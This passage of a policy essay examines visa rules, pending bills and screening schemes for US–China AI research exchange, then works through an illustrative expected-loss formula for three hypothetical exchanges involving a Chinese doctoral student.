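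China has meanwhile made it easier for foreign scientists to come. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young people in science and technology. Applicants need a degree in those fields from a well-known university or research institute, or a teaching or research job at one. Chinese embassies decide on applications. Unlike most Chinese work visas, it does not require a local employer or host. An American with a new doctorate could use it to spend several months meeting researchers at universities and start-ups. It gives no right to enter a lab, and the published rules left unclear which ordinary jobs a holder could take. Many young Chinese objected online that they already had trouble finding work. The visa was still on offer in October 2026, when a Straits Times article contrasted it with the obstacles American companies face in hiring foreigners.

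Beijing lets foreigners in and keeps some of its own researchers at home, while Washington does nearly the reverse. Chinese labs could therefore gain foreign know-how without risking much of their own, but so far few foreigners want to come.

The two governments also have a science agreement, first signed in 1979 and renewed in December 2024 for five years from that August. It now covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical technologies such as AI and semiconductors. It also has new provisions on researcher safety and data sharing. The student is unaffected, since university scientists never needed the agreement to write papers together. But government laboratories cannot use it for a joint AI project, so any exchange of testing methods under the new official dialogue would need a separate arrangement.

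### Bills before Congress

Several bills from 2025 would go further. One of them, the Stop CCP VISAS Act, would end student and exchange visas for all Chinese citizens, whatever they study. It would prevent the student from spending three months in California but not from attending the workshop.

The SAFE Research Act would deny federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with people at institutions linked to China and other countries that Washington considers hostile. Joint research and co-authored papers would count, so an American professor could lose grants because of such a paper even if everything in it was public. Hundreds of American academics signed a letter against the bill. The House added it to the annual defence bill in September 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version.

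The DETERRENT Act, which the House passed in March 2025, would make universities report every gift or contract from China, however small, and get permission before signing new contracts. None of the three bills appears to have become law. Any that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Supporters can try to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress had not finished by early December, or introduce it again.

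### The case for the rules, and the objections

In Proclamation 10043, Trump gave the argument for most of the American visa rules, writing that Beijing uses some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), a Fox News opinion piece reposted by ChinaTechNews, goes further. It argues that universities present "enormous espionage opportunities" and calls for large, rapid cuts in Chinese student visas. The administration defended the four-year limit on grounds of both security and visa fraud, while legal experts condemned it, according to *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (Quaggin, 2026).

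The argument about students is plausible, given what the KGB did with Soviet delegations. But the proclamation includes no figures, and the court cases support the argument only partly. Linwei Ding, who stole Google's chip documents, was an employee, and the proclamation does not cover work visas. Officials may have refused visas to people who would have stolen something, but nobody outside the government could tell.

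After the Pentagon expanded its list, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson accused Washington of having "overstretched the concept of national security". Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the ministry, complained more specifically in China Daily that the list now includes universities beyond those traditionally tied to the defence sector. He is right that Fudan is not a military academy, but civilian universities also do military research, and the Pentagon would say it listed the institutions for what they do. The ministry's general complaint is also less persuasive because the Chinese government cites security and development interests when it controls its own researchers' holidays.

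American universities mostly object to the loss of international students. The AAU's *Policy actions against international students* (2026) cites federal data showing that new international enrolment fell by 17 percent in 2025–26 and graduate enrolment by 12 percent. These figures cover students from every country, and the AAU also blames hostile rhetoric, so they cannot show the effect of any one rule.

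The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* reports that 83 percent of Chinese students who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. It also warns that when open collaboration stops, research may move to places outsiders can't see, so blanket exclusion can leave Washington knowing less. The brief accepts tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive fields. Such fields are hard to define in AI, where the same training method can improve a chatbot or a drone.

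The sale of Manus makes Beijing's reasons for requiring exit approval easy to understand. A government that fears losing know-how has more to gain from stopping a senior engineer than from checking conference slides. But the policy could drive people away. Damien Ma of the Carnegie Endowment told a Singapore newspaper that for keeping talent, "carrots are more important than sticks", as Nusca reports. Bloomberg wrote in September that the rules may force ambitious specialists to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. The student is at that stage, and if she thinks she will be important in five years, she has a reason to look for a post abroad now.

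Exit approval makes it harder for outsiders to meet the people who know the most. A conference in California may still attract Chinese students and professors, but fewer of the engineers who run large training jobs. Foreigners will have to meet those engineers in China, where the host company can decide who attends.

### How Britain screens researchers

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires most foreigners who want to do postgraduate study or research in certain sensitive subjects to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they apply for a visa. Citizens of the United States, the European Union, Japan and several other allies are exempt. The government publishes the list of subjects. Applicants describe their proposed research and name their past employers and sources of funding, and officials then judge each applicant's project.

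The student would not need a certificate to give a talk in London. She might need one to spend three months in a British laboratory, depending on the subject. If she did, her link to Shanghai Jiao Tong would count against her only as one part of the application. She would at least know before applying whether the rule covered her, which she couldn't under Proclamation 10043.

The British system is not necessarily more lenient. Britain rejected 1,104 scientists and postgraduates in 2022, compared with 13 in 2016, according to figures the Guardian obtained. Officials do not normally explain refusals, and applicants can lose their places because checks take so long. Case-by-case review also requires officials who can judge how the research in a machine learning proposal might be used. The US government could adopt the published subject list and individual review without the delays, but it would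 have to hire such officials first.

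## Deciding on a proposed exchange: three worked cases

Visa and export rules leave many exchanges legal, so someone still has to decide whether a particular one is worthwhile. That may be a professor inviting a guest, a company considering a visit request, or an official reviewing an application. The interagency committee of 1958 estimated what the United States stood to gain and lose from each Soviet visit. A host today can do something similar in five steps: state what the exchange should help them learn, estimate how much it would add to public sources, estimate what might leak, look for conditions that would reduce leaks while preserving the insight, and consider what would be lost by refusing.

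### Starting with a question

A good question for an exchange is narrow enough for the host to tell afterwards whether the contact answered it. "Learn about Chinese AI" is too broad because any trip would answer it. On the 2026 tour, Nathan Lambert's group wanted to know whether Chinese labs buy training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. The visitors had heard that American labs pay more than $10 million for a single one. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the Chinese researchers said the data on sale to them was fairly poor and that building environments themselves was often better.

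Visits are a poor way to answer some questions. Lambert heard many mentions of government help for the labs, but not enough to say how large it was. Company accounts would probably be a better source, at least for labs that publish them. The Lingua Sinica writer came home unsure whether a Chinese lab would release a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. Lab staff may not have known either, since their labs had probably never faced that decision.

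The host should then check whether the answer is already public. Job advertisements might have settled the point about training environments, because a lab that builds its own has to hire people to do it. In that case the visit would only have confirmed the answer.

### What the Corson panel would have restricted

In 1982 the Corson panel recommended leaving university research completely open unless the technology met all four of these criteria, according to the National Academies:

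1. The field is moving fast, and discoveries in basic science soon find practical uses.
2. It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the rival a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

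The panel gave two examples of research that should stay open. Work on monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that each bind to one target, was moving fast but offered no significant military advance. Aerodynamics had obvious military uses, but the field was mature and changed too slowly to give Moscow much help soon.

Published AI methods fail the fourth test. Know-how for running the largest training jobs comes closer to passing all four. AI develops quickly, and the panel would probably have counted this know-how as a production technique, because it covers the practical steps for turning a known idea into a working product. The last two tests are harder to judge, because a rival with few chips may not be able to use the know-how soon, and Chinese labs already train large models themselves.

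The criteria apply to technologies, but a host often has to choose between two exchanges that involve the same technology. The panel recognised that such exchanges can carry very different risks. It wrote that the danger lay in a suspect visitor's long "immersion" in a research programme, "not in casual observation".

A newer proposal, Wagner and Simon's *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (2026), also sorts research by field, using three colours. A field is green if the nature, likelihood and consequences of the risk are all of low concern, yellow if at least one is elevated, and red if two are high or the consequences would be catastrophic. In yellow fields, university security officers would consult the government and decide each case by standard criteria, which would be better than leaving professors to guess. But the red category largely follows existing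 government lists, and AI appears on both the White House's 2024 list and the Pentagon's shorter one from 2025. Read literally, the scheme could treat a talk about a published paper the same way as a year spent inside an AI company.

Such lists have a poor record. The Corson panel found that the Pentagon's list of critical technologies, then about 700 pages long, was no use for controlling scientific communication. Wagner and Simon note that in 2006 Congress's auditors judged the same list largely out of date.

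### Putting numbers on the loss

The panel's four steps from loss to harm suggest a way to compare individual exchanges:

expected loss = S × P × A × N × H

S is the chance that someone seeks the information for the rival, P the chance that a host or visitor passes it on, A the chance that the rival absorbs it, and N the chance that the rival could not have got it elsewhere. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. H is the harm if all this happens. The numbers below are illustrative, and H is 1 in every case, which represents the harm done when a rival lab uses one valuable technique that it could not otherwise have had.

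The first case is a student from Shanghai Jiao Tong University who wants to present a published paper in California. The possible loss to Washington comes from what she might hear there. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that she looks for something useful to her lab, a 0.4 chance that someone tells her and a 0.7 chance that the lab can use it. N is only 0.1, because people at workshops mostly discuss work that is already online or soon will be. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014.

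In the second case, American experts spend a day at a Chinese lab. Technicians on the 2026 tour were eager to exchange technical knowledge, so S is 0.8. P is only 0.2, because most of the visitors are writers and the others can decide what to say. A is 0.7. N is 0.3, because the model-builders on the 2026 tour worked for organisations that publish much of their work. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.034.

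Finally, suppose an American AI company offers the student a year in its training-infrastructure team, which keeps large training jobs running. S stays at 0.5, because she is the same person. P rises to 0.8, because she would almost certainly learn from these engineers while working beside them for a year. A also rises to 0.8, because she could teach her colleagues when she went home. N is 0.6, because companies publish little of this know-how. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.192, about fourteen times the expected loss from the talk. Most of the increase comes from N, which is six times as high.

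The host can estimate the insight in the same way, by multiplying the chance of a frank answer, the chance that public sources don't contain that answer, and the answer's value on the same scale as H. The student knows one part of one lab's work, so her talk might yield 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03. The lab visit might yield 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.084, and a year of working with the student 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.126.

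| | Student's talk | Day at a lab | Year's placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: someone seeks the information | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| P: someone passes it on | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A: the rival absorbs it | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| N: not available elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Expected loss | 0.014 | 0.034 | 0.192 |
| Expected insight | 0.03 | 0.084 | 0.126 |
| Decision | Approve | Approve | Refuse as proposed |
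| What would change the decision | N above 0.21 | P above 0.5 | N below 0.39 |

The last row is the most useful because it shows the host what to check. The talk would become a net loss if the organisers showed their guests unpublished work, and the lab visit would become one if the Americans were more likely than not to answer a technical question they should have declined.

Beijing would get different results. For Chinese officials, the main danger in the placement may be that the student stays in California, a loss the formula leaves out. They could approve the talk and still refuse the placement.

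### Conditions that reduce the loss

A condition is worth imposing if it lowers the loss by more than it lowers the insight. If the organisers of the lab visit left the model-builders at home, they would lose the people who ask the best technical questions. Agreeing beforehand which subjects are off limits would sacrifice much less insight. If this halved P to 0.1, the expected loss would fall to about 0.017, and the visitors could still ask everything they wanted.

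The company could put the student on a project that it intends to publish. N might then fall to 0.2 and the expected loss to 0.064, about half the value of the insight. She would know just as much about her lab in Shanghai, so the company should approve the placement on this condition.

Guidance that NIST, the US standards agency, issued in November 2025 includes similar measures. Reviewers can approve a foreign collaboration if the laboratory isolates its most advanced technology, limits what the guest can see or reviews the project more often. The Corson panel proposed comparable measures for research in what it called "gray areas". The government could bar citizens of certain countries from a sensitive project, but universities would still let them into buildings and classes. The panel would also have given the funding agency 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, but no veto. Reviewing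 manuscripts would do little about the placement, because they rarely convey know-how.

In joint research, the choice of subject can do much to limit what rivals learn about each other. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judged in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing a training run used. The paper cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Rivals could similarly agree on what inspectors measure at a data centre, although the inspectors might still notice its security systems.

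Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out joint evaluations. Two rivals could develop tests for false or biased answers without revealing much. Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance on dangerous tasks are riskier to share, because a developer can use them to make its own model more capable.

The company could also ask for a place in return. Chinese labs treat interns much like permanent staff, so an American doctoral student in one of them would learn far more than an American working beside a Chinese guest. The swap might be worth more than either placement alone, but the American would also take know-how to China, and the company would have to add that to what it loses by hosting the guest.

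### The cost of refusing

Refusing an exchange loses the insight and may provoke retaliation. Wagner and Simon complain that in American policy "the costs of isolation are ignored". An exchange should go ahead if the value of the insight plus any further harm from refusing exceeds the expected loss. Without conditions, the placement falls short by 0.066, so the further harm would have to be at least that large to change the answer. This seems unlikely, since leading American labs offer few internships to anyone and Beijing would have little reason to take offence.

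A general rule can do much more damage than a single refusal. NeurIPS dropped its ban on papers from sanctioned institutions after four days, but the Chinese response lasted longer. In its *Statement* (2026), the China Association for Science and Technology redirected travel money for NeurIPS to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. It left some room for compromise by saying it would still recognise the influence of NeurIPS papers if Chinese academic societies evaluated them fairly.

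People with no stake in the rivalry objected too. According to The Transmitter, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to referee papers for the meeting despite having no ties to a listed institution or a sanctioned country. A host who considers only Beijing's reaction will underestimate the consequences.

The host should count only retaliation that the refusal would cause. Beijing has its own reasons to keep people at home. In September 2026 it introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). If the student could not have left China anyway, Washington loses little by refusing.

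### How far to trust the numbers

All the inputs are guesses, and multiplying them can compound small errors. If each of the four chances is 1.5 times too high, the result is about five times too high. The fourteenfold difference between the talk and the placement could shrink a great deal if the errors in the two estimates ran in opposite directions. American agencies have used a similar formula, multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, to decide which sites to protect from terrorists. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that such methods have limits that can undermine their use in allocating resources.

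NIST avoids numbers for a different reason. It fears that reviewers will concentrate on the score and neglect the facts. A host who badly wants a visitor could lower S or P until the result favoured the visit. NIST's reviewers instead rate the technology, the organisation and the individual as low, medium or high risk, and base their first judgement on the highest rating. But a current affiliation with a university in a country of concern counts as high risk, so the student would start with the same rating for a four-day talk as for a year's placement. The reviewers could correct this when they considered other factors, but their judgement would also involve guessing.

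Unstated guesses are no more accurate than written ones, and they are harder to correct. If an official writes down that P is 0.2, a colleague who has been on such visits can say it should be 0.5. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) supported breaking risk into threat, vulnerability and consequences, and the principle that assessments should be documented, reproducible, defensible and complete. Two people should fill in the figures separately, and someone other than the host should estimate the loss. If reasonable changes to the figures reverse the decision, the host should look for a safer version of the exchange.

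The chances also depend on one another. A lab that badly wants a technique is more likely to ask for it and more likely to have engineers ready to use it. Suppose half of all labs are eager, with a 0.9 chance of asking and a 0.9 chance of absorbing what they learn, while the other half have chances of 0.1 and 0.5. The averages are 0.5 and 0.7, as in the student's case. Their product is 0.35, but the true chance that a lab both asks and absorbs is 0.43. Using the averages would therefore put the expected loss from the talk at 0.014 instead of 0.017. A must be the chance of absorption among labs that have already asked, here 0.86, not the average for all labs.

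The value of insight is harder to estimate than the expected loss. A speaker at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) called for better ways to measure the benefits of collaboration, and warned that a professor who gains students and funding may be mistaking a personal benefit for a national one. The host doesn't need an exact value and can just ask whether the answer is worth more than the expected loss. That threshold is about a seventieth of the harm from losing a valuable technique for the talk, and almost a fifth for the unconditional placement. The host should also name a decision that the answer could change, such as how long to delay a model for safety tests. If nobody can name one, the insight is probably worth very little.

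The formula also leaves out sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues point out that someone with access to shared systems could plant a backdoor. That risk is tiny for a conference speaker but matters for a year-long placement, so the company needs to limit and monitor the student's access even if it trusts her to keep secrets.

### Many small losses

Fourteen talks carry about as much expected loss as one placement, so a host who approves every small exchange could still give away a lot. Adding up the losses is only a rough guide, though. Suppose ten students all look for the same technique, each with a 0.2 chance of learning it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Multiplying by A and N gives an expected loss of 0.06, less than half of the 0.14 from simple addition, because the technique can leak only once. If they look for ten different techniques, 0.14 is about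 right. If the techniques are useful only in combination, the loss could be higher. Insight adds up unevenly too, since the tenth student from a lab will mostly repeat what the first nine said.

Officials should judge a programme as a whole when many exchanges involve the same subject or organisation, as the Soviet computing requests of 1962 did. The same applies when each side gives up one kind of access to gain another, which was McGrath's argument for the Cold War exchanges, or when officials are writing a rule that will cover everyone. Reciprocity also makes more sense across a programme than visit by visit. The science agreement that Washington and Beijing renewed in December 2024 requires reciprocity and closer oversight of project data, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*.

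This works only if someone keeps a record. The Corson panel wanted the government to keep a regular count of the restrictions it placed on research. A similar log of approved exchanges, listing the original estimates and what each side learned, would let officials spot repeated requests and base some estimates on past results instead of guesses.

Even if a programme is worthwhile overall, some of its exchanges may not be. The company can refuse the student a place in its infrastructure team and still welcome her to the workshop. Moscow did not protest many visa refusals in sensitive fields, which suggests that a rival will often tolerate such refusals.
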